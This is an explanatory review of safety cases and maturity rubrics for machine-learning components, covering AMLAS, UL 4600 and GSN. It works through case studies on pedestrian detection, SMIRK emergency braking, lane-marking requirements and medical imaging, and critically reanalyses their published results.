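# Industrial experience with AMLAS, UL 4600 and machine learning maturity rubrics

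## What safety arguments and maturity rubrics ask of a machine learning team

Machine learning assurance means showing, with reasons and evidence, that people can trust a product whose behaviour a computer partly learned from data, such as a car that brakes for pedestrians or a program that reads breast scans. The ML component is the part of the product trained on examples, such as the car's pedestrian detector. Teams have tried two ways of earning that trust. Some write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Others apply a graded scheme, also called a maturity rubric, which produces a score or a level. The main argument-based approaches, whose chief product is a safety case, are AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method from the University of York,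 and UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products.

### Why ordinary software assurance fits badly

Engineers normally assure safety-critical software against a specification, in a process usually depicted as the V-model. On the left arm of the V, a team breaks the system's requirements down into increasingly detailed ones, until each unit of code has its own. On the right arm, the team tests the units, and then the assembled system, against the requirements at the matching level. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, follows this model. An assessor can trace what the code does back to a design decision, then to a safety requirement, and finally to a hazard (a potential source of harm, such as a missed pedestrian).

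The chain breaks when a trained model replaces the code. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) pointed out that developers then use a training set in place of the detailed specification, and a training set is always incomplete. Training is not verification either, because it fits the model only to the examples in the set. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) states: "A training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification."

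Some functions may have no full specification. Nobody can write down the exact conditions that make something a pedestrian, which is a large part of why developers train components on examples instead. A team can still use partial rules, such as a maximum pedestrian height of nine feet, to filter out some false alarms. But it has to accept that the component will sometimes fail, and that its measured error rate is only a statistical estimate. Retraining, even on the same data, can also produce a differently structured model, and the team may then be unable to reuse its earlier safety assessment.

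Salay and colleagues also went through the 75 software techniques in ISO 26262, of which 34 apply to individual units of code. About 40% of those 34 had no meaning for an ML component. For example, a neural network has no variable names, so a rule against using one name for several purposes cannot help. Other techniques carried over unchanged, such as boundary-value tests, which treat the component as a black box. Salay and colleagues sorted the techniques themselves and counted each one equally. Still, most of the highly recommended techniques that carried over belonged to the lower risk classes, so the gap was widest in the higher ones.

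The standards have changed since 2017. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) extends ISO 26262 to AI elements in vehicles. Its drafters concluded that AI has too many applications and changes too quickly for detailed requirements, so they offered principles for a project-specific assurance argument. ISO already lists the document for revision. But the original complaint persists. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to software engineers, Shaw (2026) repeats the safety researcher Philip Koopman's point that machine learning breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic. Medicine has a similar mismatch. In *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) note that regulators devised their frameworks for software with largely rule-based behaviour.

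### The safety case and its notation

Safety cases are older than this problem. The nuclear, rail, defence and air-traffic industries have used them for years, and their appeal for new technology is that a developer can justify an unfamiliar design without a settled rulebook to follow. A very small one, adapted from the stop-sign detector that Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, use to explain AMLAS, might run as follows:

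- Claim: the detector recognises stop signs well enough for the car to halt safely on UK roads.
- Strategy: argue separately over missed signs, false reports of signs, and signs placed in the wrong position.
- Evidence: test results on images that the developers never saw.

A real safety case has many more layers, since each claim usually rests on smaller claims before the argument reaches any evidence. Most teams therefore draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at York developed in the early 1990s. The current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from a working group of the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). In GSN, a rectangle holds a claim, called a "goal", a parallelogram holds a strategy, and a circle, called a "solution", points to an item of evidence. Other shapes record context (here, UK roads), assumptions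 and justifications. A hollow diamond under a claim means that the author has not yet developed the argument for it.

An assumption in GSN is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and everything beneath it depends on it, so the assumptions in these diagrams deserve a close look. SCSC also states that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The notation gives developers, assessors and regulators a way to see where they disagree.

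Writing such an argument from scratch takes considerable effort, so teams reuse old ones. An argument pattern is a reusable template of claims and evidence with blanks for the details of a particular system. The top claim of the first AMLAS pattern, for example, is that the ML component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment, with a blank for the component's name. Paterson and colleagues warn that reuse can be dangerous when the old argument does not suit the new system. The blanks and the stated context are there partly so that teams check whether the argument fits their system.

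### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at York set out the method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). A team works through the stages alongside development and returns to an earlier stage whenever a later one exposes a fault in it. The 2025 account divides the work into 18 activities. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) count 34 artefacts, which are the documents, data sets, logs and test results that the method requires. The table lists the main ones. The team also fills in an argument pattern at the end of every stage, and the completed patterns together make up the safety case.

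| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the ML component | Safety requirements allocated to the component |
| 2. Requirements | Allocated safety requirements; system and environment descriptions | ML safety requirements; results of validating them |
| 3. Data | ML safety requirements | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification data; a log of how the team generated the data; validation results |
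| 4. Learning | ML safety requirements; development and internal test data | The trained model; a development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model; ML safety requirements; verification data | Verification results; a justification of the verification data |
| 6. Deployment | The model; system and environment descriptions; specification of the target platform | A log of deployment assumptions; a platform validation report; integration test plan and results |

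The stop-sign detector shows how one stage feeds the next. Scoping begins with the hazard that a car that misses a sign may enter a junction at speed. The team decides how many misses per 1,000 miles it could accept, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. It then works out how many signs the car will meet in that distance, how many video frames of each sign the detector will receive, and how much road the car needs to stop comfortably. This produces requirements that do not yet mention machine learning. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames when one is within 80 metres on the planned path, keep the chance of reporting a non-existent sign below 1% per frame, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

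In the requirements stage, the team translates these into ML safety requirements, which are measurable conditions on the ML component. Paterson and colleagues express all three limits as one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common score for object detectors combines how many objects the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct, and how closely its boxes match the true ones. Another requirement is that the detector maintain this score across set ranges of rain, fog, glare and darkness, and for signs that are damaged or partly hidden.

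A single average is convenient, but it can hide a poor balance between missed signs and false alarms, and the overlap of two boxes in an image does not measure distance in metres. The team therefore has to show that a model scoring 0.90 meets the original limits. Paterson and colleagues list the definition of precise metrics among the method's open questions.

The data stage fills much of the role that a detailed specification has in ordinary software. The team writes requirements for the data's relevance to the place of use, the accuracy of its labels, the balance between its classes, and its completeness across the expected conditions. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that do not occur on UK roads. It also finds too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. Part of the collection is kept from the developers as verification data and used only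 to check the finished model.

Training produces many candidate models, and several may pass the internal tests. To choose between them, the team must decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one more missed sign, and record its reasons in the development log. Verification must then be independent of the developers. The verification data deliberately over-represents hard cases, such as half-hidden signs in fog and low light. A team can add formal verification, a mathematical proof that small changes to an image will not change the model's output, although Paterson and colleagues report that these proofs do not scale to many of the networks industry uses.

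Deployment can undo some of this work because the car's computer may need a lighter software library that stores the model's weights at lower precision. The team therefore repeats the verification tests on the real hardware. It also has to plan how to monitor the model's performance on the road and wider changes that could make the original requirements out of date.

AMLAS is narrow in two respects. It takes the system safety requirements as given, and the safety case records an assumption that they are correct, so other methods have to cover the rest of the vehicle or clinical service. It also focuses on supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples before release. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) proposes an extension to systems that learn by trial and reward.

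### UL 4600 and graded schemes

The third edition of UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers the whole product, including the vehicle and any infrastructure, services and support processes on which its safety might rely. The standard lists the topics that a safety case must address, but UL sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, so the developer has to propose and defend its own. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) specifies both self-assessment and independent assessment. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, told Mobility Engineering Technology, in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it". AMLAS is closer to a working procedure but covers only one component, so a team could use it for the detector and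 UL 4600 for the car.

Graded schemes start from a list of practices or a scale of maturity. Someone checks what the team has in place and awards points, as in Google's ML Test Score, or a level, as in readiness scales. A manager can read the result quickly and compare projects, but a score need not connect any practice to a hazard. The stop-sign team could score highly for testing its data and monitoring its model without having decided how many missed signs are tolerable. A safety case has to make that connection, but it doesn't give the manager a common scale for comparing projects.

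### Four grades of industrial evidence

Published accounts of safety arguments and maturity rubrics range from hospital products to invented examples. Four grades of evidence help distinguish them: a product in service, a manufacturer's review of its own practice, a demonstrator built with companies, and an illustrative example.

A product in service provides the strongest evidence, because real use can show that the safety argument is wrong. Paterson and colleagues mention a team that applied AMLAS to a decision-support system for prostate cancer diagnosis, now in clinical trials and clinical use. Deployment revealed hazardous conditions that the design work had missed, including cases where the system classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the tissue. The team had to re-evaluate the hazard analysis behind Stage 1, which bench testing would probably not have prompted.

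In a manufacturer's review, a company compares a scheme with the way it already develops its products. The review by Laher and colleagues has co-authors from two companies, Kheiron Medical Technologies and Health Navigator. Such reviews are good evidence of whether a scheme fits regulated development in practice, but a company assessing itself has reasons to judge itself favourably.

A demonstrator is a working system that nobody relies on. Borg and colleagues built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, with several Swedish companies, and it runs only in a simulator. They believe they were the first to apply AMLAS comprehensively without being involved in its creation, so their work is useful evidence that outsiders can follow the method to the end. An illustrative example, such as the stop-sign detector, is much weaker evidence. Its creators chose the figures to explain the method,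 and how easily one stage leads to the next in the example doesn't show how costly or difficult the method is to apply.

The same grades apply to rubrics. A company's score for a live system counts as evidence from a product in service, and a rubric tried on an imaginary project counts as an illustration.

These differences matter most for reports that a method is workable. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's web page at York, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, industries across the globe have used AMLAS since 2022. The page links to three published cases, including SMIRK and one on wildfire detection by satellite. On the same page, the space company Craft Prospect describes its own wildfire work as a simulated mission. Both cases support the view that engineers can carry out the AMLAS stages, but they cannot show whether a safety case would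 hold up under a sceptical regulator's review, deadline pressure or a year of retraining.

The grade measures closeness to real use, not how much a team disclosed. SMIRK's safety case is fully public, while Paterson and colleagues describe the prostate system in only a few lines.

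## AMLAS applied to pedestrian detection

Unlike the stop-sign example, two projects on pedestrian detection used measured results. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, a group from the car supplier Bosch and from York, followed the process that York later published as AMLAS, from requirements through data to training. Borg and colleagues later took SMIRK, their simulated emergency brake, through all six AMLAS stages and adapted many of the earlier paper's requirements.

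### Requirements for a pedestrian crossing

The earlier study considers a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing on a UK road in daylight. The car must stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. Gauerhof and colleagues used this vehicle-level rule to work out what the object detector, which receives 30 camera images a second, must do. It must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres away, miss them in no more than one frame in five, and place them within 50 centimetres of their true position. The car can tolerate a single missed frame because the next component ignores changes that last only one frame.

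The 50 metres is meant to be the distance in which a car at 60 km/h can stop comfortably. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking on a damp road slows a car by about 20 km/h every second. At that rate, the car stops in three seconds and needs only 25 metres. They do not explain the other 25 metres. The difference is on the safe side, but a reader cannot derive the 50-metre figure from the hazard using the reasoning given.

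Most of their 17 requirements concern the data, and each is justified by its effect on the car. For example, the box a human labeller draws around a pedestrian must include the whole person, because a box that cuts off an arm would make the detector's position error look smaller than it is. The box must also be no more than 10% too large in any dimension, or the car will learn to treat free road as occupied.

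The team then compared these requirements with JAAD, a public set of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe. JAAD met the requirements on image format and camera position. But it had no British pelican crossings, no fog, no running pedestrians and no people with visible disabilities, and most of its pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. There was also too little information about how the JAAD team had checked its labels. Gauerhof and colleagues concluded that a public data set of this kind was not enough for their scenario, though it could help a team explore and refine its requirements.

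The team trained a detector on JAAD anyway. Its log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of false-alarm settings, was 29.03%. The rate was 46.78% for unobstructed pedestrians only 50 to 75 pixels tall, who are often the distant ones that the car most needs to detect early. These results are hard to call a pass or a fail because the requirements set no limit on this measure. The team also had no software for testing the one-in-five rule and no model of lens wear for testing the detector with a scratched camera. The study stops before verification and deployment, so its main result is the list of requirements and the faults that the list exposed in the data.

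### SMIRK's hazards and limits

SMIRK is a driver-assistance system whose only function is to brake for pedestrians on country roads. Its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work, is deliberately narrow. The road has a single lane and runs through open fields in clear daylight. The car drives at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

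The system works as a chain of checks:

1. A radar unit detects an object, and SMIRK calculates whether the car will hit it in less than four seconds.
2. If so, YOLOv5, an open-source object detector, searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If YOLOv5 finds one, an anomaly detector compares the image with the training data and rejects it if it looks too unfamiliar.
4. A few hand-written rules exclude absurdities, such as pedestrians who fly.
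5. If all the checks agree, SMIRK applies the brakes at full power.

The safety case covers steps 2 to 4. RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains SMIRK, assumes that the surrounding development complies with ISO 26262.

The SMIRK team used ISO 21448, usually known as SOTIF (Safety of the Intended Functionality), for the hazard analysis. SOTIF deals with hazards that arise when everything works as designed, for example when a working camera feeds a detector that does not recognise a child, whereas ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor. A team following SOTIF looks for the conditions that trigger such hazards, changes the design where the risk is too high, tests the known dangerous scenarios and then searches for unknown ones. SOTIF was still a candidate standard when the team used it, and ISO published the full version in 2022.

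The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake when no pedestrian is there, which Borg and colleagues call "ghost braking". They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe, but also as highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. SMIRK's requirements are therefore stricter on false positives than on misses. The ML component may miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but may produce only one false positive (a detection with no matching pedestrian) per 1,000 images.

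The 93% detection rate that SMIRK must reach within 80 metres comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the 50-centimetre limit on position errors comes from Gauerhof and colleagues, who wrote it for a different car, camera and road. Borg and colleagues confirmed in a feasibility analysis and system tests that SMIRK could work with a 93% detection rate. This is good evidence that the rate is achievable, but it doesn't show whether a car that misses a pedestrian in one frame out of 14 is safe enough.

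Other requirements have no numerical performance target. SMIRK must recognise upright pedestrians within 50 metres whatever their pose, size or appearance. Reviewers from the partner organisations added the conditions on size and appearance during a formal inspection of the specification, in which they read the document separately and then compared findings.

### Eight human figures and five shapes

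All the images come from the simulator. Its catalogue had eight suitable human figures: three men and three women in clothes from casual to business, a boy, and a male construction worker. The team ran each figure through 616 scripted scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, while the car stood still. The team also moved a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder across the road in 20 scenarios each, as examples of objects for which SMIRK should not brake.

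The images vary little otherwise, so the team gave each data set different people and shapes. The training data has two men, one woman and the cylinder. The developers' internal test data has another man and woman, with spheres and cones. The verification data has a woman in business clothes, the child and the construction worker, with cubes and pyramids.

The test is demanding because neither detector was trained on images of children or construction workers. That omission also weakens the argument about the data. One requirement is that the data include images of every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain, and the team checked the balance of ages and genders across all three data sets combined. Children make up 12.5% of the pedestrians in the combined data but do not appear in the training set.

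The team trained a small version of YOLOv5 from scratch and set its confidence threshold at 0.448, which produced one false positive per 1,000 images on data held back from training. The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so SMIRK rejects a detection when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. The team chose this threshold using data in which the only foreign objects were cylinders.

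Two further design decisions affect the results. The autoencoder was unreliable at close range, so SMIRK does not use it for objects less than 10 metres away. SMIRK also applies the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so after rejecting an object once, it continues to treat that object as an anomaly whatever later images contain.

### Results on the verification data

Engineers who had not worked on the model tested it on 208,884 verification images. The table gives the results for the four limits on detection errors.

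| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

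The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50. The slowest image in the system tests took 51.6 milliseconds to process, and the required rate of ten images a second allows 100 milliseconds for each.

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false positives, and adding the anomaly detector brought the component back under it. Borg and colleagues attribute the detector's 330 false positives within 80 metres roughly equally to pyramids and children, but their tables suggest that plain shapes caused nearly all of them. The anomaly detector removed 307 of the 330, while false positives in scenarios with human figures fell by only one across all distances.

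The 0.21% rate also understates the problem. By subtraction, only 1,000 of the verification images come from scenarios with shapes, and these produced 456 false positives, or nearly one for every two images. The rate is low because it divides by all the images within 80 metres, the great majority of which show a person. A test set with more cubes and fewer people would have given a much higher rate for the same detector. SMIRK therefore needed protection against ghost braking.

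### What the anomaly detector cost

The protection had a price that Borg and colleagues do not discuss. Within 80 metres, the number of missed pedestrian frames rose from 210 to 2,972. The anomaly detector therefore added 2,762 misses while it removed 307 false positives, or nine misses for every false positive. The number of correct detections fell by exactly 2,762 as well, so the sums agree. (One table also gives 2,972 as the number of misses within 50 metres, but the other tables give 2,927, which is the figure that fits.)

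All the added misses lie within 50 metres, which a car at 70 km/h covers in about two and a half seconds. This problem did not show up in the internal tests, where the anomaly detector removed 431 false positives within 80 metres and added only 20 misses.

The results for the individual figures, here for all distances, show where the misses came from.

| Figure in the verification data | Missed frames, detector alone | Missed frames with anomaly detector | Added misses |
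|---|---|---|---|
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |

The construction worker accounts for 92% of the added misses. Borg and colleagues label this row "males", but he is the only adult man in the verification data, so the comparison does not show that SMIRK is worse at recognising men. In the internal tests, results were almost identical for a man in business-casual clothes and a woman in casual clothes. The more likely explanation is that the worker's outfit looked unlike anything in the training data. If so, the anomaly detector worked as designed, and the problem was in the design. SMIRK is required to reject whatever does not resemble its training data, but also to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, and these requirements conflict when a pedestrian wears unfamiliar clothes.

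The paper does not comment on the worker. Its log of erroneous behaviour, which AMLAS requires, includes distant children and partly hidden pedestrians. Borg and colleagues also separately checked SMIRK's performance on children, which they call "the most troublesome slice of data", and found that it missed 0.81% of them within 50 metres.

The same check would probably have failed for the worker. The tables do not give the number of his images within 50 metres, but all three human figures went through the same scenarios, so he should appear in about a third of the 92,028 images, or some 30,700. On that estimate, SMIRK missed him in at least 8.3% of the images, above the limit of 7%. The average across the three figures was still only 3.2% because SMIRK missed the other two far less often.

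A second limit is in doubt. The requirement is that in 99% of five-frame sequences, SMIRK shall not miss a pedestrian in more than one frame. That allows 1% of sequences to fail, but the results table uses a limit of 3% without explanation. The detector alone meets both limits. With the anomaly detector, 2.3% of sequences fail, which meets only the 3% limit. One of the limits may be a misprint, but whether SMIRK met the requirement depends on which is correct.

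The failed sequences also show that the misses came in clusters. A single dropped frame delays braking by a tenth of a second and cannot make a sequence fail on its own. Yet failed sequences rose by 3,298, more than the number of missed frames. Long runs of misses are to be expected from a system that never re-evaluates a rejection.

The trade-off has a reasonable defence. SMIRK assists a driver who is already responsible for braking, so a missed pedestrian leaves the car no more dangerous than one without SMIRK, while ghost braking adds a new danger. The safety case relies on this reasoning when it treats handing control to the driver as the acceptable response to an anomaly. But it never compares the number of ghost detections avoided with the number of pedestrians missed, or explains why the trade-off is worthwhile. The argument also weakens if drivers come to rely on the system.

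Other designs avoid part of the conflict. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) described using several algorithms and sensors in parallel, so that "it's very unlikely that all of them would miss this pedestrian". SMIRK instead runs its checks in sequence, and any of them can cancel the braking. This suppresses false alarms well, but each additional check could also reject a real pedestrian.

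The safety case recorded every requirement as met, but its evidence could not show whether SMIRK met the requirement on appearance. The team's own reviewers had asked for this requirement, and the team included it in the AMLAS argument. The team also produced all the documents that AMLAS calls for and kept verification separate from development. It examined the results by age, gender, distance and walking speed, but not by clothing. Outsiders can find this gap in the tables only because the team published such detailed results. A car maker could have hidden the same gap by releasing a single average.

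Clothes meant to make people visible to drivers may also hide them from automatic brakes on real roads, according to the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). The institute tested 2023 models of the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester, according to Automotive Dive. David Kidd, a researcher at the institute, told Streetsblog USA, in *Alarming Report Shows That Two Auto Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025), that two of the cars did not respond at all to a dummy with reflective strips on its joints and limbs. The Subaru stopped in every trial except one. Kidd could not say exactly why the others failed, and the cause may be quite different from the cause of SMIRK's failures, since SMIRK operates only in simulated daylight. Still, roadway workers are an obvious group to test separately.

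### The system tests and two collisions

Frame-by-frame results don't measure whether the car stops, so the team also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes. The team chose these from more than 2,700 possible combinations of settings so that every pair of settings occurred at least once, and repeated them with random changes of up to 10%. SMIRK never braked for a shape. In all 25 original pedestrian scenarios, it began braking at the first possible moment. Four of these involved the construction worker, so SMIRK can recognise him, but four scenarios are too few to rule out a fault that affects about one in 12 close-range images.

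In two of the 25 scenarios the car hit the pedestrian all the same:

- In one, a woman starts 20 metres ahead and runs towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The gap closes in about one second. SMIRK brakes, but the car is still moving at 15.99 metres per second on impact.
- In the other, a woman starts only 15 metres from a car travelling at 11 metres per second. Braking reduces the speed to 3.11 metres per second before the collision.

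Both pedestrians appeared too close for the car to stop, which explains the collisions. It is less clear why almost a second of full braking barely reduced the car's speed in the first case, and Borg and colleagues do not discuss this.

Both runs pass the test specification because SMIRK only had to start braking. The system-level requirement is also only to begin braking when a collision is imminent, and the specification allows a slower impact where the car cannot avoid one. The ML component performed as required in both runs. AMLAS does not cover the vehicle-level question of whether a four-second warning and these brakes are adequate.

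### Technical lessons from SMIRK

Simulated data is cheap, precisely labelled and easy to reproduce, but it provides poor negative examples, which are images that teach the detector what a pedestrian is not. Real streets are full of bins, signs, dogs and shadows, while SMIRK's simulated scenes contain only what someone has scripted, and their background hardly changes apart from drifting clouds. The detector learned to tell pedestrians from simple shapes only after the team added images of cylinders to the training data. Borg and colleagues consider how to specify negative examples for simulated data an open question.

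The radar has a similar weakness. The team gave every pedestrian the same simulated radar signature and gave every shape the signature of a simple sphere. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the system test results. Such a problem takes a sensor expert to notice, unlike a simulated tree that looks wrong.

The term "false positive" caused confusion within the project. The team counted a detection as correct if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. If only a pedestrian's arm and one stray pixel of the body are visible, the true box is much larger than the arm. A detector that draws a box around just the arm then produces a false positive, even though the car should brake. Borg and colleagues therefore use "false positive" only for the model and "ghost braking" for the car.

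The distinction also affects the safety argument, because a limit on false positives controls ghost braking only indirectly. Almost all the false positives for children were loosely placed boxes around real children more than 80 metres away, and none of those would count as ghost braking. A team could therefore meet the limit by placing boxes more accurately, without preventing any unnecessary stops.

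True negatives also can't be sensibly counted, since an image contains countless places where no pedestrian stands. An ordinary false-positive rate needs that count, so the team measured false positives per image instead. This measure depends heavily on which images the team includes, as we saw with the shapes.

Choosing the final model was also a safety decision. YOLOv5 scores each trained version to find the best one, and by default 90% of the score comes from an average over ten increasingly strict standards for how well the boxes must fit. The SMIRK team replaced this with a score that required an overlap of only one half, because it was easier to explain in a safety case. The choice seems sensible for an emergency brake, where finding the person matters more than drawing a tight box. A team could also add terms for age, gender or driving conditions, but each addition makes the score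 harder to interpret, and the project would have to agree on the weights.

The team also had to decide which part of the image the anomaly detector should examine. Given the whole image, the detector could detect nightfall or heavy fog, but a cube on the road made too little difference to the overall result. The team then tried several ways of cropping the image, and stretching the detected object to a standard shape worked best. The final version is therefore better at rejecting objects, but it no longer checks the whole scene for signs that the car has left its operational design domain.

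Borg and colleagues report that SOTIF and AMLAS fitted together well. SOTIF covered the whole system, while AMLAS provided detailed evidence for the ML component. Industrial partners also stressed that the team could introduce both after building a first prototype and still use what it had learned.

### Tracing a number back to a hazard

No calculation connects SMIRK's 93% to an acceptable accident rate. This gap is common. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) notes that even a survey of ways to specify safety requirements for ML components does not specifically address how to derive them from the system's safety objectives.

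Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, tried to provide such a derivation. Their example is a lane-centring system that uses an ML component to detect lane markings on a US highway. They say that AMLAS offers only high-level guidance on writing requirements, even though Hawkins and two other co-authors helped create it.

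They begin with the whole vehicle, whose probability of leaving its safe driving area must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this they derive a limit for the perception system, whose estimate of the car's sideways position may be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 consecutive frames. A further limit allows fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detected lane marking. Finally, they turn these limits into targets for the model, including an accuracy of at least 0.889.

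The last step is based on the probability of a long run of frames with no detection. If each frame has no detection with probability *p*, and frames are independent, the probability of 94 such frames in a row is *p*⁹⁴. Setting this equal to a failure budget of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ gives *p* = 0.798, the published limit.

Real errors are not independent, because a faded marking will probably confuse the detector in the next frame too. For the accuracy target, Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore let the chance of an error grow by 5% with every frame. They do not print the full formula, but the following condition reproduces their result:

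*p*¹⁴³ × 1.05^(0 + 1 + … + 142) < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

The formula gives *p* < 0.027, and hence a minimum accuracy of 0.973. If this is the formula they used, it is flawed, because the growing probability of an error exceeds 1 roughly halfway through the sequence.

The final requirement is much weaker than the calculated one. Shahbeigi and colleagues lowered the required accuracy from 0.973 to 0.889, citing test results and the vehicle's other safeguards. This raises the permitted error rate from 2.7% to 11.1%, and they give no calculation for the change, so engineering judgement decides the number here too. Their account is still better than a borrowed figure, because an assessor can see where they used judgement and ask for the reasons. They have deferred the full derivations to a later paper.

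Shahbeigi and colleagues' treatment of robustness may be more useful for a system like SMIRK. AMLAS suggests separate requirements for performance and robustness, whereas they divide the operational design domain into smaller parts, such as sunny and rainy conditions, and set performance requirements for each. If the SMIRK team had treated each kind of clothing this way, the 7% limit would have applied to the construction worker separately. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a newer framework that also uses a pedestrian braking system as its example, lists clothing among the variations that may cause such a system to fail. Deciding how finely to divide the domain is difficult because each new attribute multiplies the number of combinations to test.

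ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 after the SMIRK study, extends the automotive standard ISO 26262 to AI and is also meant for use with SOTIF. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), it recommends that teams derive AI safety requirements from several sources, including the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, a definition of the possible inputs, and weaknesses found in operation. Using weaknesses found in operation goes beyond the usual emphasis of AMLAS, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises for concentrating on development and having little tool support.

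Not every product needs all three documents. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 to a component that estimates a battery's remaining charge, but leaves out SOTIF because the system has no complex sensors. A pedestrian braking system relies on a camera and radar, so its developers would need SOTIF as well.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that existing standards do not provide that breakdown for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. A manufacturer that followed ISO/PAS 8800 would therefore still have to justify a figure like SMIRK's 93% itself.

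## Safety arguments for medical imaging: breast screening and prostate pathology

Medical companies also find it hard to trace a performance target back to a hazard. Laher and colleagues, a team led from NHS Digital (then the technology body of England's health service), compared AMLAS with the practices of two manufacturers. One makes a program that advises radiologists whether to recall a woman whose mammogram may show cancer. Two people currently read every mammogram, and the program would replace the second reader. The other company predicts which patients are most likely to need unplanned hospital care, so its staff can coach them beforehand.

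The researchers held three short workshops with each company, where they went through statements from the AMLAS guidance and asked whether the company already worked that way. Neither company built a safety case for the review.

| AMLAS stage | What matched | What differed or raised doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Both companies considered how the model's decisions affect patient care | Neither explicitly linked the scope of the ML component to a safety assessment of the whole system |
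| 2. Requirements | Both set performance targets and had ways of handling unreadable or missing data | Neither derived its targets from system safety requirements |
| 3. Data | Both kept some data out of training | Neither set safety requirements for the data |
| 4. Learning | Both tested successive models and discussed trade-offs | Neither used a model development log in its safety process |
| 5. Verification | Both tested their models and agreed that developers should not see the verification data | Laher and colleagues found no difference, though one company said extra data might be hard to obtain |
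| 6. Deployment | The breast-screening company releases a frozen model, monitors it and has a mixed team approve changes | AMLAS had little to offer on monitoring, later changes or the hospital's part |

### Targets without hazards behind them

The breast-screening company measured its program's sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy women it clears) at every site, along with recall and cancer detection rates. The risk-prediction company required an "area under the curve" above 0.80. This score measures how reliably a model ranks patients who will need care above those who will not, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The company also wanted the model to miss no patient who went on to suffer an extreme event such as death.

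These are reasonable targets, but neither company had derived them from hazards. Both treated a good score as evidence of safety. The breast-screening company said that performance and safety were hard to separate for its product, but added that safety also depends on how a hospital uses the program. Laher and colleagues object that a general score may not apply to every type of patient. SMIRK had this problem when its good average score hid poor results for the construction worker.

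As a partial remedy, the risk-prediction company proposed explaining in the safety case what follows from optimising a particular measure. For example, a team that concentrates on avoiding missed patients will raise sensitivity, but a smaller share of alerts will be correct.

The second major mismatch was that both companies used the data their partner hospitals could supply instead of writing the data requirements that AMLAS calls for. The patients in these records resemble those the product will serve, but the records leave out people who do not attend and groups whose data the company cannot get. A model may still work for those people, but the company has to test whether it does.

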